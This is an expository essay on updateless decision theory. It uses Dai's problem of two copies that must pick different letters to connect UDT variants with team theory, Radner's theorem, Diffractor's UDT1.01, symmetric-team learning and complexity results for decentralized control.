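Economists were studying such problems half a century before Dai. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) credits Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with founding team theory. A team is a group, such as a firm's sales staff, whose members share one objective but know different things. Each member has a policy, a rule for turning what they observe into an action.

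*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) defines a set of policies as *team-optimal* if no other set has a lower expected cost, and as *person-by-person optimal* if no team member can lower the expected cost by changing only their own policy. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) treats "person-by-person optimal" and "Nash equilibrium" as synonyms.

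If we treat the copies as members of a team, a team-optimal set of policies is a best map. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a team manager who knows what information every member has and calculates everyone's strategy. Members who calculate for themselves can reach the same strategies if they communicate. Dai's copies can't communicate, so in UDT1.1 each copy does the manager's whole calculation and carries out its own part.

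Person-by-person optimality becomes a weaker standard as the team grows. Sanjari and Yüksel consider teams with infinitely many members, where the cost is an average over all of them. Changing one member's policy doesn't change the average, so every set of policies is person-by-person optimal.

### Radner's theorem

In 1962, Radner found conditions under which members who check only their own actions have checked the whole plan. Sanjari and Yüksel state his theorem for teams whose members choose numbers as actions and can't affect what the others observe. A set of policies is team-optimal if

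- the cost is a convex and differentiable function of the actions, whatever the state of the world;
- no set of policies can push the expected cost down without limit;
- the expected cost stays finite when the members change their policies slightly;
- the policies are *stationary*, meaning that, given what a member has observed, the expected cost has zero slope in that member's own action.

The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so the function takes its lowest value at any point where it is flat in every direction. If the function is also differentiable and is flat in each member's own direction, then it is flat in every direction.

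Suppose Dai's copies have to share a load of 10 units. Copy 1 carries *x*, copy 2 carries *y*, and both try to minimise (*x* + *y* − 10)² + *x*² + *y*², which penalises effort as well as a wrong total. Copy 1's best reply to *y* is (10 − *y*)/2, and copy 2's best reply to *x* is (10 − *x*)/2. Only *x* = *y* = 10/3 satisfies both, and it is the best plan. Repeated best replies lead to this plan even from a mistaken belief. If copy 1 thinks that *y* is 0, it chooses 5. The best reply to 5 is 2.5, the best reply to 2.5 is 3.75, and the sequence converges to 10/3. In the coin problem, by contrast, further reasoning only confirmed the agent's pessimism.

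Differentiability matters too. Suppose each copy picks a height from 0 to 10, and each receives the lower height in dollars. The corresponding cost is convex but not differentiable where the heights are equal. Any two equal heights are an equilibrium, including 0 and 0, although 10 and 10 is best.

Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which of several best plans the copies should follow. If effort adds nothing to the cost, the cost is (*x* + *y* − 10)², and every pair that adds up to 10 is a best plan. If copy 1 follows (4, 6) and copy 2 follows (6, 4), each carries 4, and the total is 2 short of 10. A *strictly* convex cost, whose graph lies below the line joining any two of its points everywhere between them, avoids this problem because it allows only one best plan.

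Dai's copies choose letters, but a designer can turn each choice into a number by letting the copy return A with some probability. The payoff still fails Radner's first condition, which requires the value halfway between two plans to be at least the average of their values. Halfway between *f*₃ and *f*₄, each copy tosses a fair coin and the expected payoff is $5, but the average of the two maps' values is $10. If both copies could see the same coin, they could mix the two maps and still get $10 every time. They couldn't earn more this way, because Yüksel and Saldi prove that independent shared randomness doesn't improve the performance of such teams.

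This failure is also why Dai's copies have to act differently. If the members of a team are interchangeable, swapping their policies in a best plan gives another best plan. With a convex cost, the plan halfway between the two is at least as good, and it treats the members alike. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) proves that, under continuity conditions, a convex team of interchangeable members acting in continuous time has a best plan in which they all use the same policy.

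### Payoffs that are sums

The simplest case is a payoff that is a sum with one term for each output:

$$U(f) = \sum_{x} u_x(f(x))$$

The agent maximizes the total by maximizing each term. Dai's urn problem, where the agent scores each prediction separately, has this form. So does the textbook decision, in which an agent makes one observation and only its response to that observation matters. Its expected utility is a probability-weighted sum over the observations it might have made, so textbooks don't need input-output maps.

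With two inputs and two outputs, the payoff is a sum of this kind only if *U*(AA) + *U*(BB) = *U*(AB) + *U*(BA). The two sides are $0 and $20 in Dai's problem and $30 and $0 in the coin problem, so neither payoff is such a sum. The button game's payoff isn't one either, since its two sides are $500 and $200, but separate choices were enough there because obeying was better whatever the other player did. A payoff of this form is therefore sufficient for separate choices to be enough, but not necessary.

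Even when payoffs add across inputs, the agent has to hold its other outputs fixed when it chooses one. Suppose that output A earns $1 on input 1 and loses $5 on input 2, and that output B earns nothing on either. The best map returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. A UDT1 agent that expects its two outputs to match calculates that returning A on either input would lose $4 in total, so it returns B on both and earns nothing instead of $1. Its belief that the outputs are logically correlated causes this mistake, and the outputs then match as it expected.

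### Affine environments

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, whose series includes *UDT1.01*, looked for a wider class of problems in which UDT1 might do well. In Diffractor's model, the agent sees a sequence of observations and acts after each one. Something in the environment may be predicting the agent, so the probability of the next observation can depend on the agent's whole map, including its outputs in situations that never arise.

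An environment is *locally affine* if this dependence is affine, which means linear plus a constant. Suppose there are two possible actions and two possible observations, each labelled 0 and 1, and call the observations so far a history. The probability of seeing 1 after history *h* is then

$$P_h(1) = c_h + \sum_{h'} m_h(h')\,\pi(h')$$

where π(*h*′) is the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history *h*′. The numbers $m_h(h')$ don't depend on π, so changing the action at *h*′ has the same effect on what follows *h* whatever the agent does elsewhere.

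The absolute values of these numbers make up the *influence measure* of *h*, which measures how much each action affects what happens there. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action at *h*′ changes the probability of what comes after *h* by 3 percentage points. In counterfactual mugging, paying on heads raises the chance of a favourable prediction by δ, so δ is the influence of the action on heads over what follows tails.

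The strong version of the condition requires the formula to give a valid probability for every possible map. The influences on any one history then can't add up to more than 1, because otherwise the agent could choose a map for which the formula gives a value above 1 or below 0. This limit excludes an environment that punishes the agent for any departure from one prescribed map, since every action would have a large influence on the punishment.

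Diffractor also used influence to address the worry that an updateless agent will keep acting on its early mistakes forever. Roughly, the agent does what is best for its present situation if that situation's probability exceeds the influence its action there has on the start of the sequence. If the influence is larger, the effect on the start matters more.

### The Surprise Game

Affine probabilities don't guarantee an affine expected utility. Diffractor's example is the *Surprise Game*, in which the agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with probability *p*, the same as the probability that the agent fights. The expected utility is

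$$0.5(1 - p) + p(1 - p) = -p^2 + 0.5p + 0.5$$

A win requires both a fight and an unprepared monster. The probability of each is affine in *p*, so the probability of a win is a product of two factors that both depend on *p*. The best choice is to fight with probability 1/4, which gives an expected utility of 9/16, compared with 1/2 for always taking the safe reward and 0 for always fighting.

This game has only one input, so it doesn't yet involve coordination. A small change brings that in. Suppose the agent is equally likely to find itself on a north road or a south road, and the monster on each road is prepared with the probability that the agent would fight on the *other* road. If the agent fights with probability *p* in the north and *q* in the south, its expected utility is

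$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(p + q) - pq$$

The probability of each observation is still affine, but the best plan is now to fight on one road and play safe on the other, which gives 3/4. The agent has to choose which road to fight on, just as Dai's copies have to choose which of them picks which letter.

Diffractor concluded that UDT1 isn't guaranteed to find the best map even in locally affine environments, and proposed settling for a good one. The agent keeps a guess about its whole map. It then takes the action that, by its estimate, would be worth taking slightly more often in its present situation. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks the probability is above 1/4. Accurate beliefs should then stay close to 1/4.

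### Improving Dai's copies by small steps

How well would gradual improvement work for Dai's copies? Let *p* be the probability that the program returns A on input 1, and *q* the probability that it returns A on input 2. If the copies randomise independently, each expects

$$V = 10\,[\,p(1 - q) + (1 - p)q\,] = 10(p + q - 2pq)$$

The slopes of this payoff are

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p} = 10(1 - 2q) \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial q} = 10(1 - 2p)$$

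Both partial derivatives of *V* are zero at *p* = *q* = ½, where *V* is $5. Writing *a* = *p* − ½ and *b* = *q* − ½ gives *V* = 5 − 20*ab*. The payoff falls if *p* and *q* move away from ½ in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the point is a saddle.

Suppose the program repeatedly changes *p* and *q* by small amounts in proportion to the slopes. Each step shrinks *a* + *b* and stretches *a* − *b* by the same small proportion. If *p* = *q* at the start, *a* − *b* stays zero, so the program ends at the saddle with $5. From any other start, *a* − *b* grows in size until the program reaches a winning map, which is *f*₃ if *p* was larger and *f*₄ if *q* was larger.

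This needs a smaller tilt than Nesov's proposal, because *p* and *q* no longer have to lie on opposite sides of one half. Suppose *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.39. If each copy gives its best reply to these beliefs, both return A and get nothing. Small steps instead raise both numbers towards one half and widen the gap between them. By the time *p* reaches 0.50, *q* is about 0.45, and from there *p* climbs to 1 as *q* falls to 0.

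A designer with no reason to treat 1 and 2 differently would start on the unlucky line, *p* = *q*. A tiny random nudge is enough to leave it, provided the copies share the nudge. From this line, Diffractor's rule of taking the favoured action outright does worse than small steps, because copies with equal beliefs about the two numbers switch letters together and get nothing, as they do in fictitious play.

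Small steps can also end at a map that isn't the best. If the agent in the coin problem starts with less than a one-third chance of picking $20 on each face, every step lowers both chances, and it ends up with $10. Diffractor expected small steps to work well in practice, because such methods seldom get stuck when there are very many quantities to adjust. Dai's problem gives this some support, since the steps lead to the saddle only if they start exactly on the line *p* = *q*. The die version is evidence against it, because the agent needs a higher starting chance of picking $20 to end up with $20 than it does with the coin.

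### Copies that must share a strategy

On the line *p* = *q*, the program ignores its number. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies common-payoff games in which interchangeable players must use the same strategy. In one example, two self-driving taxis choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. This is Dai's problem with the payoffs rescaled and no numbers given to the players. The best shared strategy is again for each player to flip a fair coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5.

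Their main theorem is that any local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. That is, if no small change made by all the players together raises the payoff, then no change of any size by a single player does either. To see why, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let every player shift a small probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two change is proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the original strategy wasn't a local optimum.

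In Dai's problem, if both copies return A with probability 0.4, each expects $4.80. One copy acting alone could raise this to $6 by always returning A. If both copies instead raise their probability of returning A by ε, the expected payoff is 4.80 + 4ε − 20ε² dollars, which is an improvement as long as ε is between 0 and 0.2.

When AI agents share one set of learned parameters and training has reached a local optimum, the theorem implies that retraining a single agent can't raise the shared payoff, so at least two have to change. Emmons and colleagues also show that, outside certain degenerate games, players who may act differently can improve on a shared local optimum by small changes if and only if it involves randomising. For example, if one taxi slightly favours the passengers going home, the other does better by heading to work. In games with two to five players, two to five actions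 each and randomly drawn payoffs, the best shared strategy they found could be improved in this way in 36% to 60% of cases.

Players who share a strategy can still act differently if the strategy responds to an input. Emmons and colleagues allow for this by letting players choose complete contingency plans before they know their roles. For Dai's copies, a shared strategy is then a mixture of the four maps. Tossing coins is no longer a local optimum, because shifting a little probability to *f*₃ raises the payoff. The copies can also share the strategy of always using *f*₃, which is worth $10.

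An input doesn't always help an agent that improves by small steps. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and otherwise nothing. If the robots aren't numbered, they do best by all choosing *a*, because randomising would produce exactly one *b* and nine *c*'s at most 39% of the time. If each robot is given its own number as input, the map "*b* for robot 1, *c* for the others" earns more. But a team that starts with everyone choosing *a* won't find this map by small steps, because any slight departure lowers the payoff.

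Jessica Taylor's 2016 post on memoryless Cartesian environments contains the result about best maps and causal reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues note that their proof resembles hers. Taylor's agent forgets its earlier steps, so its separate occasions for acting are like players who share a strategy. The agent judges how likely it is to be in each situation by the expected number of times it would be there. If a map included an action that failed the causal test, shifting a little probability to a better action would raise the expected utility, so the map couldn't have been the best. In Dai's problem, *f*₃, *f*₄ and the pair of coin tosses pass the test.

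A commenter on Taylor's post later argued that every best map also passes a similar test for an evidential agent. This agent assumes that its choice settles its output wherever it sees the same input and leaves its outputs on other inputs unchanged. He added that the result fails if the agent also takes into account links between its outputs on different inputs. He saw no good way for an evidential agent to coordinate across inputs, and thought it would have to judge whole policies in advance.

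## Keeping the search for a map affordable

Comparing whole maps takes very little computation in Dai's problem because there are only four. The number of maps is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so each extra input multiplies it by the number of outputs. With twenty numbered copies and two letters, there are 2²⁰ maps, just over a million.

### Counting the maps

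An agent that acts repeatedly has many more inputs, because each history of observations is a different input. Suppose the agent acts *n* times and sees one of two observations after each action. It can then find itself at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 decision points. (Its own earlier actions add no further inputs, because the map already determines them.) With two actions to choose from, the counts are:

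| Steps | Decision points | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

A computer that evaluated a billion maps per second would finish the five-step problem in about two seconds and the six-step problem in about 292 years.

Ordinary planning avoids this. If the environment responds only to what the agent has actually done, the agent can start at the last step, find the best action for each possible record of actions and observations, and work backwards. For ten steps, this takes about 350,000 choices between two actions. The method fails when something predicts the agent, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging, because what the agent would do at one point can then affect what happens at another.

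Diffractor argued that no general shortcut exists. For any map, we can imagine an environment that rewards an agent for following that map in every conceivable situation and punishes any departure from it. Trying a losing map rules out only that map, so an agent that can only try maps one by one must try about half of them on average.

Diffractor concluded that progress would require assumptions that rule out most environments, and that UDT had come little closer to running on a computer in a decade because it lacked such assumptions. One example is the assumption that an environment is locally affine. In the ten-step problem, this reduces the quantity of numbers needed to describe the environment from more than the number of maps to about four million.

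### Complexity results for teams

An environment that rewards a single map is contrived, so a designer might hope that problems with short, natural descriptions are easier. Engineers had already studied this question for teams of processors that can't communicate, a problem Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) call silent coordination in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*. Each processor observes something and makes a decision, and a table lists the satisfactory combinations of decisions for each combination of observations. The task is to determine whether any decision rules always produce a satisfactory combination. If the processors shared their observations, this would be trivial, because they could pick a combination from the table.

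With two processors and two possible decisions each, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If one of the two processors has three possible decisions, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but no known polynomial-time method finds one in every case. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that the problem is also NP-complete for three or more processors with two possible decisions each.

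A larger version of Dai's problem shows a similar jump in difficulty. Suppose Omega makes many numbered copies and lists the pairs that must return different letters. With two letters, a program can give A to one copy, B to every copy paired with it, A to every copy paired with those, and so on, until it finishes or finds a clash. With three letters, the task is graph three-colouring, which is NP-complete.

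If the aim is the best average result instead of guaranteed success, the problem is hard even when each member has only two options. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that finding the best rules for a two-member team is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if every cost is 0 or 1. They trace the difficulty to the lack of a simple test for whether a person-by-person optimal plan is also team-optimal. Some kinds of structure make the problem easier. For example, silent coordination has an efficient algorithm if the two observations are readings of the same quantity with bounded errors.

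Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extend the analysis to teams that act over many steps. They study how hard it is to determine whether any plan achieves a given total reward when there are fewer steps than possible states of the world.

| Who acts | What they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the full state of the world | solvable in polynomial time |
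| One agent | partial information | PSPACE-complete, so probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents | their own partial information | NEXP-complete, so certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

The last result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The number of maps also grows doubly exponentially.

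Their proof uses a game much like Dai's. The environment picks two squares on a grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their tiles break a rule about which tiles may be neighbours. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty coin tosses are enough to pick two squares from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, but each agent's map has to cover more than a million squares. A problem with a short description can therefore require a very large map.

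The hardness holds for two agents even if their combined observations reveal the full state, according to the journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete if, in addition, neither agent's actions affect the other's situation or observations. If the agents also have a single shared goal and every action carries the same penalty, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

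These results apply to UDT1.1 because one program can act as every member of a team if its input specifies which member it is. A program that always found the best map would solve all of these problems, so it can't be fast on all of them. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that such results concern the worst case, and that an algorithm's average performance may matter more in practice.

### Infinitely many inputs

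An agent with unlimited memory has infinitely many maps to compare, which one participant in the discussion of McAllister's formulation raised as an objection to UDT1.1.

Another participant replied that any infinite object in a problem statement already comes with a finite description, and that solving the problem means turning it into a finite description of the answer. The objector agreed in general but thought this didn't fix the rule. UDT1.1 leaves the mathematical intuition and the utility function unspecified, so they can handle infinite histories in any way that works. But the rule explicitly includes a comparison of maps, and a finite description of the set of maps doesn't give the agent a way to find the best one.

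The second reply was that UDT1.1 defines what makes a decision optimal but doesn't specify how to compute one. If an agent's prize is whatever whole number it names, no answer is best, and the agent's resources limit how well it does. An agent can usually find a finite approximation that improves with more resources. The objector hadn't realised the rule was meant this way and accepted the answer, though he wanted to know when such approximations exist.

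However, copies that use an approximation must all use the same one. Suppose that in Dai's problem AB pays each copy $10 and BA pays each $12. Copy 1 runs out of time after checking *f*₃ and follows it, so it returns A. Copy 2 finishes the search and follows *f*₄, so it also returns A. Both get nothing, although copy 2 found the best map. A designer can prevent this by limiting the number of maps each copy checks instead of the time it spends.

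An agent can write out a finite map as a table, but it would need some finite way to represent an infinite one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prefer UDT1 because they would rather avoid reasoning about infinite maps at all.

### What a map can't plan for

Choosing a map at the start has another cost, which a faster computer wouldn't remove. The agent chooses with the knowledge it has at that time. Suppose it will win $10 for correctly guessing whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If it fixes its answer before doing any calculation, it expects $5. If it works out the digit first, it gets $10. In general, if *x* is what the agent will learn, *y* is its action and *f* is the payoff,

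$$\max_y \mathbb{E}[f(x,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y f(x,y)\Big]$$

so choosing after learning *x* is at least as good as choosing before, as long as the choice doesn't affect *x*. A map can do equally well if *x* is one of its inputs, because it can then say "if the digit is even, answer *even*".

But some of what an agent learns can't be among its inputs. Diffractor distinguished plannable observations, which a map can list in advance, from unplanned ones. To choose a map, the agent has to calculate things like the expected utility of following it or how an action in one situation affects another situation. These results influence what the agent does, so they work like observations, but the map has no entries for them. The agent could add entries for them, but choosing well from the larger set of maps would take more calculations, whose results the map wouldn't cover. Diffractor concluded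 that no agent can plan its response to everything. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of its two obstacles.

Demski and colleagues would instead want the agent to use evidence when Omega's prediction is based on that same evidence. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging with a $10 request and a $100 prize, where the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best map has the agent pay only if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best map has the agent ignore the tosses and always pay.

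They would like an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way. But its beliefs before it has done any calculation can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to stick to what they recommend. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest using the agent's complete set of beliefs as the input. However, a statement listing all those beliefs is longer than any the agent has yet considered, so the agent has no probability for that input.

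### The compromise: UDT1.01

Diffractor's compromise was for the agent to choose one action at a time, as in UDT1, using whatever it had worked out so far. UDT1.01 begins with the rule of taking whichever action would be worth taking slightly more often, and says which beliefs the agent should use to judge each kind of effect:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs it had at the time of the affected event. Suppose a driver rescues the agent from a desert only if he predicts that it will pay him once they reach town. In town, the agent judges the value of paying by what it believed in the desert.
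- For effects on other branches, it uses its last beliefs from before it knew which branch would occur. In counterfactual mugging, these are its beliefs before the toss.
- A correction allows for later mistakes that the agent could foresee. An early commitment can have effects of its own, for example on someone who can see the commitment but can't predict a later choice, and the later agent wouldn't take these into account.

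The effects on the agent's present situation can outweigh a promise it would have made earlier, if they turn out to be much larger than it expected at that time.

The rule also needs less information than a full map. The agent only has to know how much an action changes the utility it expected earlier, not which situations the action affects. Diffractor estimated that the agent would have to track roughly as many numbers as there are actions times histories, or about 2,000 instead of four million for the ten-step problem.

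Diffractor's supporting result concerns an agent that may run any algorithm on its unplanned observations. In any plannable situation, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mix does at least as well as adding a little of any other algorithm. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor called concerningly strong. Even under those assumptions, the result covers only small changes, so an agent can still be stuck on a map that making several changes at once would improve.

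Diffractor deliberately gave up coordination between branches, so copies with equal beliefs about the two numbers still lose in Dai's problem. The extra terms don't help, because they measure the effect of changing one output while the others stay as expected.

Nesov's slight tilt works only if both copies have the same tilt. UDT1.01 has one advantage here if the two copies count as separate branches, because each then judges its effect on the other by the beliefs the agent held before Omega copied it, which both copies share. But nothing in the rule makes the tilt favour different letters for the two numbers.

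### Answering questions on behalf of an earlier self

Diffractor planned *UDT1.01* as a series of ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth. The third post appeared in April 2024, and the series seems to have stopped after the fifth, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, although the sequence page still lists the algorithm as forthcoming.

The fifth post is about how an agent can consult earlier beliefs on questions it hadn't considered at the time. Diffractor proposes storing a procedure instead of a list of beliefs. Given a question, the procedure computes a probability in time proportional to the question's length.

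Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. Saying "the trillionth digit" takes only a moment, which is too short to calculate the digit, so the procedure treats it as uncertain and the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the procedure can compute the answer immediately, and the agent keeps its money.

To build such a procedure, Diffractor started with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by having simulated traders bet on them. In the standard version, the price of any statement can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm can't price one alone. Diffractor sorted the statements into infinitely many levels, with longer statements on higher levels. Traders betting on one level can look only at prices on that level and below, so pricing a statement takes a finite amount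 of work.

Three problems remained:

- Traders can't use the prices of long statements to correct those of shorter ones. Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 relies on corrections of this kind.
- Traders can make an action seem to have a large influence on earlier events by betting a fraction of a cent. The agent might then keep following bad early decisions. Diffractor thought an auction might prevent this but hadn't worked out how.
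- Early beliefs about very long statements will inevitably be worthless, so the agent needs a way to ignore them.

Diffractor thought that someone else could probably get further and encouraged others to try.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Trust* compares UDT1 and UDT1.1 by asking whether an agent would want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its payoff depends only on how it behaves. They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later calculation. They don't think anyone can build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do new work in each situation.

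UDT1 fits that picture better, but their proof for it assumes that the agent has no coordination problems, which rules out cases like Dai's problem. Without this assumption, a UDT1 agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent. They conjecture that adding further consistency requirements to logical induction would allow a version of UDT1 that reasons well about its own calculations.

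Work on learning agents has returned to comparing whole policies, but only a limited number of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a finite set of candidate policies, some of which may randomise. At each step, the agent calculates how well each candidate would do in the worst environment it considers possible, picks the candidate with the best worst-case result, and samples an action from that policy. It then updates its beliefs on what it observes. The calculation can allow for environments that respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem.

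The amount of computation in each step depends on how many candidate maps the agent keeps. For Dai's problem, a designer could let the chance of returning A on each number vary in steps of one tenth, which gives 11² = 121 candidates, including *f*₃ and *f*₄. With ten inputs instead of two, the same grid has about 26 billion candidates. When there are many inputs, the designer therefore has to leave out most maps, and the agent can't choose one that was left out.

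## When the copies are not exact copies, or receive the same input

Dai proposed UDT1.1 for agents with the same source code and the same preferences, and in his example the two copies receive different numbers. If any of these conditions is missing, UDT1.1 can fail however much computing power the agents have.

### Copies that receive the same input

Suppose Omega copies the agent but doesn't number the copies. Then there is only one input, and the two possible maps are "return A" and "return B". Both are worth $0, so UDT1.1 takes the first and both copies return A. No deterministic program can do better, because it always returns the same letter on the same input. If each copy flips its own fair coin to choose a letter, the expected payoff is $5.

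*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares the differing game with the matching game. An agent playing against its own copy always wins the matching game, but it wins the differing game at most half the time, and never if the copies' random number generators also give the same outputs.

Classical game theory treats these as the same game, since only the labels differ. Superrational reasoning, in which an agent assumes that others who reason as it does will reach the same choice, gives them different results. The post's author concluded that no theory of rationality will ever let an agent win the differing game against an exact copy, and that theories like TDT won't produce the neat game theory people had hoped for.

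A commenter who worked on distributed computing was less surprised. In that field, getting identical processes to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems, and they aren't equivalent when the processes can't communicate.

Another commenter pointed out that players who can see their own numbers can choose differently, with player 1 taking option 1 and player 2 taking option 2. This is Dai's problem. The author replied that, in that case, twins in the prisoner's dilemma needn't act alike either. That is true, but an agent choosing a map would still have both twins cooperate. Before it knows which twin it is, the agent has an even chance of getting nothing or $1,001,000 from the map "cooperate on 1, defect on 2", an average of $500,500. Cooperating on both numbers gives it $1,000,000.

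The second commenter also suggested that the players could use a signal from their surroundings, as drivers use a traffic light. Game theorists call the result a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player gets a signal and none gains by ignoring it. But a traffic light works because it shows red to one road and green to the other. A signal that looks the same to both copies is another shared input, so they will respond to it identically.

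Copies that can communicate have another way out. The commenter from distributed computing described a standard method for electing a leader:

1. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results as an *n*-digit binary number.
2. The copies exchange numbers.
3. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one returns one option and the other copy returns the other.
4. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses a coin to choose its option.

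The numbers are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the final coin tosses then fail half the time. In Dai's game each copy therefore expects

$$10\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\right) \text{ dollars,}$$

which is $5 with no tosses, $7.50 with one and about $9.995 with ten.

The author objected that a communication channel is useless to an exact copy, since it can ask itself what it would send and know that it would receive the same message. This is right if the copies' coins always agree, but not if they are independent. In the independent case, UDT1.1 can use the method unchanged. Each copy's input is now a pair of numbers, its own and the other's, and the best maps assign different letters to (3, 5) and (5, 3), using the coins to distinguish the copies as Omega's numbering did.

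### Agents that want different things

Dai posed a harder game in the comments on McAllister's post. Two agents are identical except for their preferences, and each knows the other's source code. Each chooses C or D and can't randomise. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Column returns C | Column returns D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row returns C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **Row returns D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

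As before, the agents need to differ, but now the one that returns D gets 5 and the other gets 4.

Suppose each agent lists the four joint plans, assumes that both will follow whichever plan it picks, and values the plans by its own payoff. The row agent's favourite is "row D, column C", worth 5 to it. The column agent's favourite is "row C, column D". Each carries out its own part, so both return D and get nothing. A shared tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because neither agent has a tie to break. Each agent wrongly assumes that the other will pick the same plan. That assumption was safe when they had the same preferences.

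Identical agents avoid this problem in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they know that they will act alike, they only have to compare these two outcomes, and both prefer mutual cooperation. In Dai's harder game, the agents get nothing if they act alike, and they disagree about which way of acting differently is better.

Even exact copies can prefer different maps if each cares only about its own money. Suppose the twins are numbered 1 and 2, and each reads its number before choosing a map. Twin 1 prefers "defect on 1, cooperate on 2", which pays it $1,001,000 if both follow it. Twin 2 prefers the reverse. Both defect and get $1,000 each. If they had chosen a map before reading their numbers, they would have gotten $1,000,000 each. In Dai's original problem, the timing made no difference.

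*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a difficulty of this kind among the field's open problems. According to the post, *indexical* values, which refer to the agent's own position as "money for me" does, are not reflectively consistent. An agent about to be copied would want its successors to count both payoffs, but each successor cares only about its own.

If the copies were once a single agent, treating their preferences as part of the input would solve the harder game. The original agent would have an even chance of becoming either player, so it would assign a value of 4.5 to each outcome in which the copies choose differently, and break the tie as usual. Nesov thought this wasn't very interesting, because in most games the other player isn't and never was your copy.

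Dai saw no principled way to decide between 4,5 and 5,4. He thought that if the agents reach one of them, it must be through incidental details of how they are built, which he called "jumbles of wires". He asked whether anyone could spell out that reasoning and show that it also gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Merging preferences, or leaving the choice to game theory

Researchers had hoped that agents pursuing their own preferences, and taking logical correlations into account, would reach an outcome that was good and fair to all of them. When Dai first published the two-copy problem, he suspected that this might be unachievable, because logical correlation didn't guarantee a good outcome even for two copies that wanted the same thing. He suggested working from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and working out how to get the agents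 to join.

Merging does turn the harder game into the easier one. If both agents maximise the sum of their payoffs, the two ways of differing are worth 9 each, and a shared tie-breaking rule picks one. But the agents then have to agree on how to merge. Give the row agent's payoff a weight of *w* and the column agent's a weight of 1 − *w*:

$$\text{row D, column C:}\quad 5w + 4(1-w) = 4 + w$$

$$\text{row C, column D:}\quad 4w + 5(1-w) = 5 - w$$

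The plans tie only when *w* is one half. Otherwise, the agent with more weight gets the 5. Equal weights don't settle the matter either, because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all the row agent's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 14 and 13, with the higher total going to the plan the row agent prefers.

Getting the agents to join is a separate problem. An agent known to insist on D can expect the other to return C, because getting 4 is better than getting nothing. The human who wrote down 9 against a UDT agent exploited the same weakness.

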